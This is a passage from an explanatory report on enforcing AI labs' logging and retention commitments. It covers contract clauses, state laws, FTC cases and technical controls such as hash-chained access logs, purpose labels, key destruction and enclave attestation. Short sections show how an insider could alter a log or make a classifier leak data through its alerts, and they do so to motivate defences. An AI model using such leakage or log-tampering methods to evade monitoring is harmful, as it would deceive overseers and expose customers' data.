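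Larkfield can put stronger remedies in its contracts:

> The dated copy of this commitment attached to the order form is part of the contract and prevails over all other terms, including any that the customer's staff accept online. The customer may appoint an independent auditor once a year and after any incident. Larkfield will pay for the audit if it finds a material breach. If Larkfield wrongly stores or uses the customer's content, it will pay one month's average fees for each incident, as an estimate of the customer's cost of responding. It will owe nothing if it deletes content up to seven days late and discovers and reports the delay itself. If Larkfield wrongly discloses the content or trains a model on it, it will instead pay the customer's proven loss, including lost profits, up to five times the previous year's fees. No limit applies if the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent.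 After any material breach, the customer may leave immediately, receive a refund for unused services and owe no further minimum payments. Either side may ask a court to order compliance or the preservation of evidence. Larkfield will publish a summary of every arbitration decision about this commitment without identifying the customer. Anyone whose personal data appears in the customer's content may enforce the limits on its storage and use, but may not claim the agreed damages.

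Under these terms, the manufacturer could recover $1.2 million of its $5 million loss, or all of it if Larkfield was grossly negligent. A higher cap would protect customers better, but a single leak could affect many of them at once, and their combined claims could bankrupt the lab, leaving it unable to pay any of them. The seven-day exception makes the agreed sum easier to defend, since a month's fees for one prompt deleted a day late would look like a penalty. It also gives Larkfield a reason to report small delays.

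### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover

Customers have little reason to sue a lab for deleting safety logs too early, even though the public may need those logs. State law can help enforce the lab's promise to keep them.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with biological weapons.

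The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about the company's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow SB 53 more closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Congress could override both laws.

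Neither law sets a retention period for customers' prompts, and both apply to a logging promise only if it concerns catastrophic risk. For example, if Larkfield were large enough and wrote in its framework that it kept thirty days of traffic to detect work on biological weapons, California could penalise it for keeping only seven. If Larkfield broke its promise to delete prompts by day 37, it would harm customers' confidentiality but might not misstate anything about catastrophic risk. Larkfield should therefore put the minimum period in its framework as well as its contracts, and rely on the contracts and the FTC to enforce the maximum.

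SB 53 gives limited protection against later changes. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days, but it does not have to warn anyone beforehand.

### Employees who report a broken promise

An engineer who finds old prompts in a backup may be the only person who can prove that a lab broke its promise, but SB 53 would probably not protect that engineer. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and protect reports about catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53.

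California's general whistleblower law is more useful. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. Because breaking a promise to customers can be deceptive under federal law, a report that a lab broke its logging commitment may be protected. In the European Union, whistleblower protection expressly covers breaches of data protection law and extends to contractors.

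These laws offer much less protection to an employee who goes straight to the affected customer. Larkfield can add its own protection:

> Employees and contractors may report a suspected breach of this commitment to the responsible executive, the customer's independent auditor or a government agency. Larkfield will not punish or sue anyone for an honest report, or use a confidentiality agreement to prevent one. Anyone who makes such a report may enforce this clause.

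Without the last sentence, the engineer might have no right to enforce a promise that Larkfield made in a contract with someone else. The clause directs reports to the auditor rather than the customer because the evidence might contain other customers' prompts.

### Changing the rules for data already collected

A lab has to be able to revise its commitments, but it is harder to decide whether a new rule can apply to data that customers supplied under the old one.

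Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, promised on its website not to rent out customers' personal information without explicit consent. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company began renting it out anyway in April 2003, along with the age ranges and gender of customers' children. On 20 June it rewrote its privacy policy to allow this, without alerting existing customers. It kept renting out their data until about 1 July and earned $4,608 from the rentals overall.

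The FTC accused Gateway of deceiving customers about the rentals and about its promise to notify them of changes. It also alleged that applying the new policy to old data was unfair in itself. The unfairness allegation matters most for a lab because it could apply even if the lab had kept its original promise until it changed the policy.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004) explains that the settlement required Gateway to get customers' express, opt-in consent before sharing the old data or applying any later material change to data already collected. An FTC official said at the time, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway's original policy had only let customers opt out of future changes, so a lab can't assume that a similar clause lets it reuse old prompts.

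The case settled, so no court ruled on the unfairness claim. The FTC could also point to a concrete injury, because customers received unwanted mail and telephone calls. If a lab merely kept old prompts for an extra sixty days, the agency might struggle to show substantial injury. It would have a stronger case if the lab trained a model on the prompts or showed them to outsiders.

In its February 2024 warning about quiet changes, the FTC applied the Gateway principle to companies that want to train AI on existing users' data. It also cited a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had retroactively widened the list of third parties it could share data with. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), the company paid $75,000 and had to destroy DNA samples it had kept for more than 180 days.

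Anthropic handled its 2025 change to consumer terms much more openly than Gateway had. According to *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic notified existing users in the app and required them to choose a training setting by 8 October to keep using Claude. The five-year storage period applied only to new or resumed chats from users who allowed training.

The word "resumed" weakens that protection, because a user who adds one line to a year-old conversation may bring the whole conversation under the new terms. The consent is also questionable, since Anthropic trained on chats unless users opted out. *Anthropic Privacy Update*, a news article on the change, mentions concerns that the notice's design nudged users towards sharing.

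That article gives the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic's announcement is dated 28 August but gives 8 October, so the company probably extended the deadline and edited the announcement without changing its date. The extension helped users, but the edit shows why even announcements need a version history.

Anthropic keeps old versions of its formal terms, such as *Service Specific Terms* (2025), which is marked as replaced by a newer version. Comparing versions can reveal important changes. Anthropic previously stated in those terms, without exception, that its technology gave it no access to customers' content on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but it now makes that statement subject to the rules for covered models. Anthropic also emails customers when it updates its main legal documents, but its list of those documents omits the help pages that contain the thirty-day limit.

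Anthropic's business contract takes thirty days' notice to change, and changes "will not apply retroactively". This could mean that a new retention period does not apply to prompts Anthropic already holds. But Anthropic could also argue that keeping those prompts longer from now on is a future act, and therefore not retroactive. Larkfield can avoid the ambiguity by tying each record to the date it received the data:

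> Larkfield will keep every version of this commitment and its related help pages online, with their dates and a comparison showing each change. It will email customers the old and new wording at least 28 days before it stores more data, keeps data longer, uses it more widely or gives more people access. The change will not apply to a customer until the customer's current contract term ends, except that Larkfield may add a serious threat to people or computer systems to the list of permitted investigations after the 28 days. A customer that objects to such an addition may leave with a refund. Data stays under the version in force when Larkfield first received it, even if the customer sends it again, unless the customer's administrator expressly agrees to a change. Silence and continued use do not count as agreement.

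The exception for new threats matches Larkfield's emergency power, which lasts at most 28 days. If Larkfield sends the notice on the first day, it can continue the investigation without a gap, but it must reveal the general type of threat early.

Keeping old data under the old rules takes Larkfield little effort, because it deletes most of its safety log by day 37. Only flagged content and data kept for investigations or legal reasons will need the old rules for much longer. Re-sent conversations are harder to handle, because one request may contain text from both before and after a change. Larkfield would have to separate the two or apply the stricter rules to the whole request.

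### A new model on weaker terms

Anthropic can reasonably call its June 2026 rule for Fable 5 a new offer, since customers could keep ZDR on the older models.

Customers can reply that they paid for a service they expected to improve, and that their competitors would use the better model. Labs also retire old models, and once every model with the original terms is gone, a customer must accept the weaker terms or leave.

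A contract prevents a lab from requiring data retention for new models only if the original promise covered them. If a lab promised a customer zero data retention (ZDR) for all its services without reserving an exception, selling that customer a new model only with retention would break the promise. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement reserved an exception. It protected signed orders from later updates, but services and features launched after the customer signed came under new terms as soon as the customer used them. An engineer who tried a new feature could therefore accept weaker terms for the whole company before its lawyers had read them.

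A lab can fairly offer a separate model with weaker terms if the old promise did not cover that model, someone with authority accepts the terms, and the customer can keep using the old model for the period it has paid for. The lab breaks its promise if it moves customers to the new model automatically or withdraws the old one early to force them to switch. The offer could also be deceptive if the lab had advertised ZDR as permanent while planning to end it.

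Larkfield's commitment needs an explicit exception because it covers every model the company sells to businesses. Without one, Larkfield might have to choose between withholding a powerful model and releasing it with too little monitoring.

> If a new model creates risks that Larkfield cannot manage under this commitment, Larkfield may offer it under a separate one. It will publish its reasons and a comparison of the two commitments. The new terms will apply only after the customer's administrator accepts them and turns on the model, and only to data sent to that model. Larkfield will keep its existing models available under this commitment for at least twelve months, and until the end of any contract term the customer has already agreed to. If it has to withdraw a model sooner, affected customers may leave with a refund.

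Twelve months is a long time to use an outdated model, and many customers will switch sooner. The clause gives them time to negotiate or move to a competitor, but it does not entitle them to Larkfield's best model on the old terms.

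## Technical controls that hold a lab to its promise

Contracts and statutes are mostly enforced after a lab has broken its promise. Technical controls can prevent some breaches and preserve evidence of others, even if someone at the lab wants it gone. Each control suits one part of a logging commitment and still requires the customer to take something on trust.

| Promise | Control | What the customer still has to trust |
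|---|---|---|
| Only approved reviewers read content | A single viewing tool and a tamper-evident log | Nobody reaches the data by another route |
| The lab uses content only for listed purposes | Labels that travel with the data and block other jobs | The labels are correct and cover every system |
| The lab deletes content on time | Destroying the encryption key | No decrypted copy or spare key survives |
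| Staff never see content | Customer-held keys, and secure hardware that proves which code reads the data | The chip, the code and the servers that run the main model |

### Recording who reads the log

A lab can allow only a few approved reviewers to open the safety log, and require them to use a single tool and give a reason each time. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* commits the company to allowing human access only for safety review or incident response, under a published reason code, and to recording each view in an activity feed that the customer can read. Eligible customers have to ask Anthropic to turn on the feed. The feed covers access by people, so customers should not expect an entry each time software scans their data.

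Export limits stop a reviewer from saving what the tool displays. Anthropic promised them in June and had dropped the promise by late July. A reviewer could still photograph the screen but is unlikely to do so for 100,000 prompts, so the limits mainly prevent bulk theft. According to Lutkus, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review* is the white paper with the technical details of Anthropic's design. A customer could ask for the paper and have the export limits written into its contract.

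Anthropic describes its access log as one that "reviewers cannot suppress or modify". That description doesn't cover the engineers who run the log's servers. A tamper-evident log makes any change detectable, including changes by those engineers. The simplest version is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the previous hash. Suppose the rule is to multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of the request that the reviewer opened, and keep the last two digits.

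| Entry | Request opened | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 29 × 7 + 30 = 233 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 33 × 7 + 8 = 239 | 39 |

An insider who wants to hide that someone read request 45 could delete the second entry and recalculate the rest. The hashes would then be 12, 14 and 06. This shorter log is consistent, so only someone who knows that the latest hash used to be 39 can tell that an entry is missing. If the lab alone holds that number, the insider can replace it too. The lab therefore has to send the latest hash to customers or an auditor at short intervals. If it does so every hour, an insider has at most an hour to alter an entry unnoticed.

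With two-digit hashes, a forger could easily invent an entry that brings the total back to 39. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so nobody can find a matching forgery in practice.

Checking a hash chain means reading every entry, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four entries, A to D, the lab hashes each one, combines the hashes of A and B and those of C and D, and then combines the two results into a "root". To prove to a customer that entry C is in the log, the lab supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The customer hashes C, repeats the two combining steps and compares the result with the root. For a million entries, the proof needs twenty hashes. The lab must publish one root for everybody, or it could show each customer a different log.

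Neither structure can detect an access that nobody recorded. If an engineer queries the database directly instead of using the viewing tool, the log has no entry to check. For the same reason, a hash check would not have detected that Anthropic failed to record classifier flags for eleven months.

### Labels that block forbidden uses

Ordinary access control checks who is requesting data. Enforcing a promise about how data is used also requires checking the purpose of the request, because an engineer may be allowed to use prompts to investigate an attack but forbidden to train a model on them.

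Sen, Guha and colleagues (2014), in *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems*, described a system that made this kind of check at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Privacy staff wrote rules in a language called Legalease, and an inventory called Grok tracked which programs used which data. A Legalease rule forbids or allows something and then lists exceptions. Part of Larkfield's list of uses would look roughly like this:

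```
DENY DataType SafetyLog
EXCEPT
  ALLOW DataType SafetyLog UseForPurpose MisuseInvestigation
  ALLOW DataType SafetyLog:Metadata UseForPurpose CountryEnforcement
```

Grok needed little human help to attach Legalease's data types to the columns that programs read and wrote, and it followed the data from one program to the next. A small team set up the system, which every day checked millions of lines of code written by several thousand developers.

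Meta's more recent system can also block a forbidden data flow while a program is running (*How Meta enforces purpose limitation via Privacy Aware Infrastructure at scale*, 2024). Engineers can first run it in a mode that only logs violations, which gives them time to fix legitimate programs before they turn on blocking. A lab would probably need the same transition, since sudden blocking could stop legitimate programs, including its misuse detection.

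For a safety log, the label has to pass to everything computed from the data. Summaries of a prompt, classifiers trained on it, and those classifiers' scores all inherit the prompt's label. If someone submits a job to train Larkfield's main model on those scores, the system refuses it. This enforces the ban on indirect training, which a promise about "customer content" might not cover.

However, the engineer who submits a job usually also declares its purpose, and could describe commercial training as misuse detection. Software can't settle what counts as safety, so Larkfield still needs its responsible executive to approve new uses. Labels also disappear when someone copies text into a system that doesn't recognise them. If a lab runs 50,000 data jobs a day and its labels cover 98 per cent of them, 1,000 jobs a day go unchecked. A lab that relies on labels should publish the percentage of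 jobs they cover.

### Deleting data by destroying its key

A lab may hold dozens of copies of an encrypted prompt across its databases and backups. If it destroys the only key, all of them become unreadable at once.

Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes how a customer can hold that key in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and remove Anthropic's access. The customer's key encrypts, or "wraps", the data keys that encrypt the prompts, so Anthropic has to ask the customer's cloud provider to unwrap a data key before it can read anything. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that each of these operations appears in the cloud provider's audit logs. These logs give the customer a record outside Anthropic's control to compare with the access feed. The comparison is rough, because automated systems also use the key and one unwrapped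 data key may open many prompts.

These keys have gaps that a customer can easily overlook. They cover only "certain data at rest", so the customer has to ask whether this includes classifier scores and reviewer notes. Anything Anthropic stored before the customer enabled the key stays under Anthropic's own keys. OpenAI offers a similar service but says it applies to application state, such as saved conversations, which it treats separately from its abuse monitoring logs. OpenAI may therefore still be able to read the safety log after a customer withdraws its key.

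Destroying a key also does nothing about text that someone has already decrypted. Suppose monitoring software unwraps a data key on day 3, reads a prompt and writes a summary to an investigation file that the lab encrypts separately. The customer withdraws its key on day 5, which makes every stored copy of the prompt unreadable. But the summary remains, as does any data key still in a server's memory, and a model trained on the prompt is unaffected.

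Mistakes with customer-managed encryption keys are permanent. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* warns that the company cannot recover data if the customer deletes or disables the key, and that the customer cannot turn the feature off once it is on. With OpenAI, too, the only remedy is a new workspace. An intruder who takes over a customer's cloud account could delete the key to destroy the evidence of the intrusion.

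A single key per customer also doesn't work for a rolling deadline, because destroying it deletes yesterday's prompts along with last month's. Larkfield could instead create a new data key for each customer every day and destroy each key by day 37. With 10,000 customers, it would have about 370,000 keys in use at a time, which software can manage. Before destroying a key, Larkfield would have to re-encrypt any flagged requests it was entitled to keep.

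### How EFS and PSP handle a request

The table shows what happens to a request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), as Anthropic described it in September, and under Private Safety Processing (PSP), as OpenAI described it in August. The PSP column covers customers with ZDR.

| Step | EFS | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Where content goes | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this option | Infrastructure the customer controls |
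| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer controls the encrypted storage |
| What reads the content | Anthropic's automated systems, over a rolling window of traffic | OpenAI's automated systems, across related requests |
| What signal leaves | Flags go to the customer; Anthropic gives no limit on what it receives itself | OpenAI receives a category and a severity; the customer receives the full alert |
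| Who reviews a flag | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated monitoring | The customer's staff, who may share content with OpenAI |
| What the lab can do next | Enforce its usage policy, though the announcement sets out no procedure | Decide on enforcement from the signal; the customer can appeal |

Each part of EFS is optional. A bank could move its logs to its own storage, but Anthropic's reviewers could still read them if the bank did not also choose fully automated review. If a client asks the bank who can see its data, "We use EFS" is therefore an incomplete answer.

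Both systems are very new. OpenAI was offering PSP by November, and Anthropic had begun offering EFS by December. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared in August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

In August OpenAI said it was developing a hosted version that would store content on its own infrastructure, under keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. But under Private Retention with PSP, OpenAI's staff may read the encrypted logs if the law requires it, which makes sense only if somebody can decrypt them. OpenAI may hold a key, or it may need the customer's help. A customer should find out which, because only the second arrangement protects the customer from a court order addressed to OpenAI.

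Storing logs with the customer also leaves open whether a court could order the lab to produce them. In US civil cases, a party may have to produce documents under its "control" as well as those it possesses. If a lab can read a customer's logs whenever it likes, a litigant could argue that the lab controls them. Neither company had addressed this by August.

Amazon customers have a third arrangement. AWS requires customers of the three Fable models to accept a setting called "aws_review", according to *Data retention*, its November documentation for the Bedrock service. Under this setting, AWS staff may read the prompts and outputs that AWS keeps, but AWS does not pass them to Anthropic. An older setting, "provider_data_share", remains, but AWS shares nothing under it today. Its name suggests that Amazon originally planned to send the data to Anthropic, which would explain the warning at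 launch that data would leave Amazon's boundary.

The customer in effect trusts Amazon's reviewers instead of Anthropic's. But AWS enforces the customer's own choice well. If an account is set to zero retention, Bedrock refuses any request to a model that requires retention, and the customer can add a rule that prevents its developers from changing the setting. The setting applies to one region at a time, so the customer has to set it in each region it uses.

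### Whether staff can see the content

OpenAI's staff write the software that reads ZDR customers' content, even if they cannot open that content themselves. Anthropic is in the same position. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, helped to shape EFS. In a statement that Anthropic published, the bank says it keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

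It is less clear where that software runs. Sholto Douglas, who works at Anthropic, said on X that the monitoring is "done via automated systems we provide to you", which could mean it runs inside the customer's account. But Anthropic warns that customers may pay their cloud provider for "egress" (moving data out), which suggests that in some configurations the content leaves the customer's account before the software reads it.

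Restricting alerts to a small set of values limits what the lab can learn from them. Suppose PSP had 20 categories and five levels of severity. Each alert would have 100 possible values and could carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A malicious engineer who altered the classifier to leak data through its alerts would need about 60,000 alerts to leak a 50-kilobyte file of source code, but only 20 to leak a 128-bit encryption key. The limit protects large documents well but does little to protect short secrets, and the timing of the alerts could carry more information.

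Customers therefore need some assurance about what the software does, and confidential computing can provide part of it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) describes confidential computing as hardware that isolates data in an enclave, called a trusted execution environment, while software is using it. Ordinary encryption protects stored data, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on it. The enclave keeps the decrypted data out of reach of the people who run the machine.

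An enclave can also prove which program it is running, a process called attestation. For a customer's safety log, it could work as follows:

1. The lab publishes its monitoring code, and an outsider compiles it and calculates the program's hash.
2. The lab loads the program into an enclave. The chip calculates the hash of what was loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. The customer's key service checks the chip's signature and compares the two hashes.
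4. If they match, the service releases the key, and the program can read the log.

If an engineer adds a line of code that copies prompts elsewhere, the hash changes and the customer's key service does not release the key. Content can still leak in four ways.

The chip might have a flaw, or its maker might have lost control of a signing key. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes a system built on this kind of hardware and designed so that nobody, including Meta, can read the messages users send to it. Meta still cautions that the specific guarantees depend on which threats the hardware and the whole system were designed to resist.

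The published program might also be harmful or carelessly written. Attestation only identifies the code, so someone has to read it to find these problems. But a lab has good reason to keep part of the code secret, because attackers could test prompts against a published misuse classifier until one got through.

The software will change too. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties, along with appeals, incidents and trust boundaries. If the customer must approve each update, a defence against a new attack could be delayed for days, but if the lab can update the program alone, the customer is again relying on the lab's word.

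Larkfield can reduce the last two problems by splitting the software in two. A small outer program controls what leaves the enclave, and a classifier runs inside that program and can communicate only through it. Larkfield publishes the outer program and seldom changes it, but keeps the classifier secret and updates it freely. A malicious classifier could then leak only as much as the permitted signals can carry. It could still miss attacks or raise false alarms, so outsiders need to test it.

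Finally, the content also exists outside the log. The main model has to read a prompt before it can answer, normally on servers that the lab controls, and an enclave around the monitoring software doesn't protect the prompt during that earlier step. Without protection there too, the promise that "our staff cannot see your prompts" applies at most to stored prompts. A white paper on confidential inference by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic discusses two ways to provide it: AI chips with built-in protection, and a bridge between a protected processor and an ordinary AI chip.

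Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets a stricter standard for the company's own cloud AI. Not even Apple's staff may see a user's data during processing, and the system may not retain the data afterwards, even for debugging. A lab cannot copy this design in full, because a system that retains no data cannot detect an attack spread over three weeks. EFS and PSP need the same protection during processing, but they also need to retain data afterwards.

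### When the customer is the suspect

Anthropic says that customers in regulated industries wanted their own staff to review flags, because those staff already have clearance to read the material. They also have more context than a lab does. A bank's security team can find out in minutes whether an employee who sent an odd series of requests was running an authorised test, and the team has a strong reason to act if someone has stolen the bank's key.

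This works much less well if the person who receives the alerts is misusing the model. At a ten-person company, the administrator who reads them may be the attacker. A criminal group could register a company to become a customer. Even an honest customer might ignore alerts or avoid investigating a valuable employee. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the first two risks by approving customers individually, but they approve each customer once, and the customer's staff can change afterward.

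PSP handles this better than EFS as the companies have described them, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can restrict an account whatever the customer does. But OpenAI could not tell a real intrusion from a security company's authorised test by category and severity alone, so it would have to either trust the customer's explanation or risk cutting off a legitimate business. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that zero retention moves the work of gathering evidence to the customer, and that OpenAI's system is no substitute for a company's own forensic records.

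Attacks spread across customers are also harder to detect. The hacktivist who rotated among stolen API keys might have left only a few suspicious requests in each owner's log. If every log sits in a separate account under a separate key, someone has to compare them to detect such an attack, and only the lab deals with all the owners. It could compare limited signals from each log, but more detailed signals would reveal more about each customer's work. Neither company has published figures on how many attacks this kind of monitoring would miss.

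Customers can also alter the logs they hold. The hash chain helps here too, with the roles reversed, so that the customer keeps the log and the lab keeps the latest hash. If the customer later hands over its log for an investigation, the lab can tell whether anyone has removed an entry. The customer should add random text to each entry before hashing it, so that the lab cannot confirm guesses about its contents.

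Larkfield's police clause also needs adjusting. It requires two trained reviewers to read the content, and Larkfield's reviewers cannot do that if the customer holds the only key. Both sides can choose an independent reviewer in advance to read it instead.

> **Access, use and deletion.** Each time a person views the safety log, Larkfield will record the reviewer, the request's ID number and the reason in a tamper-evident log. It will publish that log's latest root hash every hour and let customers verify the entries about their own data. Its software will block any job that reads the safety log for a purpose this commitment does not allow, and Larkfield will publish the share of its data jobs that the software covers. It will encrypt each customer's data under a new key every day and destroy every copy of that key by day 37, after re-encrypting only the data an exception allows it to keep.

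> **Customer-held logs.** A customer may keep the safety log in its own storage, under its own keys, for at least 30 days. Larkfield will hold only the log's latest hash. Larkfield's monitoring software will run in attested secure hardware and send Larkfield at most 20 signals a day, each with an account number, a category and a severity. The customer will receive a copy of every signal. Larkfield will publish the code that enforces these limits, which do not apply to reports of child sexual abuse material. Someone who does not use the flagged account must review each severe signal within 24 hours. If nobody does, or if the same severe signal returns after a review, Larkfield may restrict the account until an independent reviewer named in the contract has seen the relevant content. If the independent reviewer finds a credible risk of death or serious injury, they will warn the police.

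Twenty signals a day are still enough to leak a short secret, so the customer's copy matters. An alert that matches nothing in the log suggests that the classifier is faulty or that someone has tampered with it. The 24-hour deadline is too long to stop an intruder who can take over a company's systems in three hours. Larkfield's real-time classifiers would have to stop the most dangerous requests in the meantime, but they assess each request on its own.

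The independent reviewer also costs money and is one more person who can read confidential material. A bank may refuse to let the reviewer see privileged legal documents. Larkfield would then have to either restrict the bank's account based only on a category and a severity, or let the bank investigate itself.

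## Auditing whether the promise is kept

Larkfield's responsible executive will certify each year that the company kept its commitment, and its software will record who read the safety log. Because Larkfield employs the executive and runs the software, an outside auditor has to test both the certification and the records. The FTC's experience shows that even an outside review can easily miss serious violations.

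### Why the FTC's assessments missed violations

The FTC's orders against Google and Facebook in 2011 and 2012 required regular outside assessments. David Vladeck, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would check that the companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, found that the published assessments bore little resemblance to that description.

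Google's assessor evaluated seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme and employees who worked on it. The assessor looked for some evidence of each point, such as a published privacy policy or a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue arose. A company could pass on all seven points and still use phone numbers collected for security to target advertising.

Accountants call this kind of review an attestation. Managers write down assertions about what the company does, and the assessor gives an opinion on them. Gray points out that this can become circular, when the assessor certifies that a programme is reasonable because managers assert that it is. An attestation also rarely uncovers what managers have overlooked, and Gray says oversights and poor disclosure cause most of the FTC's privacy cases.

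The companies also chose the standard they were assessed against. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* distinguishes an audit, which uses predefined criteria, from an assessment, which certifies that a company meets a standard it set itself. Google and Facebook wrote their own checklists instead of using the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles. A letter from the FTC's files, published by the privacy group EPIC (2018), describes Facebook's programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

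Chris Hoofnagle of Berkeley had raised similar doubts in 2016, after studying assessments of Google and the camera maker TRENDnet. In the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he argues that many policymakers wrongly consider assessments as rigorous as formal audits. Outsiders could do little to correct that impression because the FTC published the assessments heavily redacted. The public version of Google's 2012 assessment was 22 pages long and covered products as different as search and YouTube. The redactions also limit Gray's criticism, since the redacted text could contain some of what she found missing.

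The best-known failure is the assessment of Facebook for February 2015 to February 2017. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance", according to Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018). But Facebook had discovered in late 2015 that an app developer had sold millions of users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). The Jersey Evening Post reported that the assessment did not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale.

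Engadget dates the app's data collection to 2014, before the assessment period began, while EPIC's *FOIA Cases* says the collection lasted until 2016. Either way, Facebook learned of the sale during the period. An assessor who asked for a list of known incidents and got an honest answer would have learned of the sale too.

In emails that EPIC obtained, FTC staff had also complained that PwC's 2015 report did not show whether and how Facebook had dealt with the effect of acquisitions on its privacy programme. They had similar concerns about the 2017 report. The same problem could arise at an AI lab if it bought a start-up whose servers held prompts that the lab's deletion software never reached.

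### What later orders changed

Facebook's 2019 settlement addressed several of these weaknesses. According to the FTC, the assessor must gather facts, sample and test on its own, and must not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, which reports to a committee of Facebook's board every quarter. Facebook's managers can't attend the committee's meetings with the assessor, according to a legal article on JD Supra.

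The FTC made similar changes to its data security orders. In *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), the agency explains that assessors must keep their working papers and hand them over on request, and that it decides every two years whether to reapprove an assessor. Gray describes a further step in the 2017 case against Upromise, a college savings service. The FTC alleged that Upromise had submitted assessments that were too narrow, and the new order required the company to get the agency's approval in advance for the scope and design of future assessments.

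These changes make it harder for a company to pass an assessment on its managers' word alone. But Facebook still selects its assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and a lab that is not under an FTC order does not need that approval.

### What a SOC 2 report establishes

Business customers who ask a supplier for evidence of its controls often receive a SOC 2 report, an attestation under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type I report, an accountant judges whether the company had designed suitable controls on a particular date. A Type II report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and the accountant also tests whether the controls worked throughout it.

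Gray infers that the Google and Facebook assessments were probably SOC 2 engagements, although both companies wrote their own checklists. A normal SOC 2 report is more useful because the auditor applies criteria published by the American Institute of CPAs.

Suppose Larkfield's managers describe a control under which a program deletes expired prompts every night. The accountant picks 25 nights, confirms from the records that the program ran without errors each time, and reports no exceptions. This is good evidence that the program ran, but it isn't evidence about prompts in a research database that the program doesn't cover, because Larkfield's managers decided which systems and controls to include.

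A customer should also check which categories the report covers, because only security is compulsory. Confidentiality, which includes disposing of confidential information, and privacy, which deals most directly with limits on use, are both optional. Privacy covers only personal information, so a manufacturer's secret process could fall outside it. The report may also exclude the cloud company that holds the data. An accountant can list several failed tests and still give a favourable opinion, so the list is worth reading too.

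### Carrying out the audit

The auditor first collects every promise and turns each into a claim that a test could show to be false. These promises include statements outside the official privacy policy, which the assessments Gray read did not appear to consider. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* for Meta defines "commitment" to include what the company tells consumers in settings, press releases and blog posts. An auditor using that definition at Anthropic would find two help pages with different rules for flagged prompts.

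Exceptions can make a precise promise untestable. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to delete or de-identify information within 120 days after a user deletes it, except where this is "technically infeasible" on its existing systems. Unless Facebook lists the data it considers infeasible to delete, an auditor can't tell a violation from an exception.

Definitions cause similar trouble, because an auditor who accepts the company's definition of a term has already decided the result. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, Facebook gave device makers such as Apple and Samsung special access to profile information, and argued that they qualified as "service providers" under its consent order.

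Next, the auditor maps where the data goes. Gray says such maps are usually central to a privacy audit, but found no sign of them in the redacted assessments. Larkfield's written reviews of new uses should already contain some of the details needed for the map. The auditor can then compare the map with Larkfield's storage bills. If Larkfield pays for twelve petabytes and the map accounts for only nine, Larkfield has to explain the other three.

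The auditor then samples entries from the official viewing log to look for poor reasons for reading a prompt. Because this sample can't reveal a visit that nobody logged, the auditor also picks connections from the database's own records and looks for the matching entries in the viewing log. The auditor should also ask an employee without approval to try to open a prompt. Gray quotes a security expert who describes a similar test for passwords. An assessor checks that the company has a strong password policy, while an auditor tries to set a weak password.

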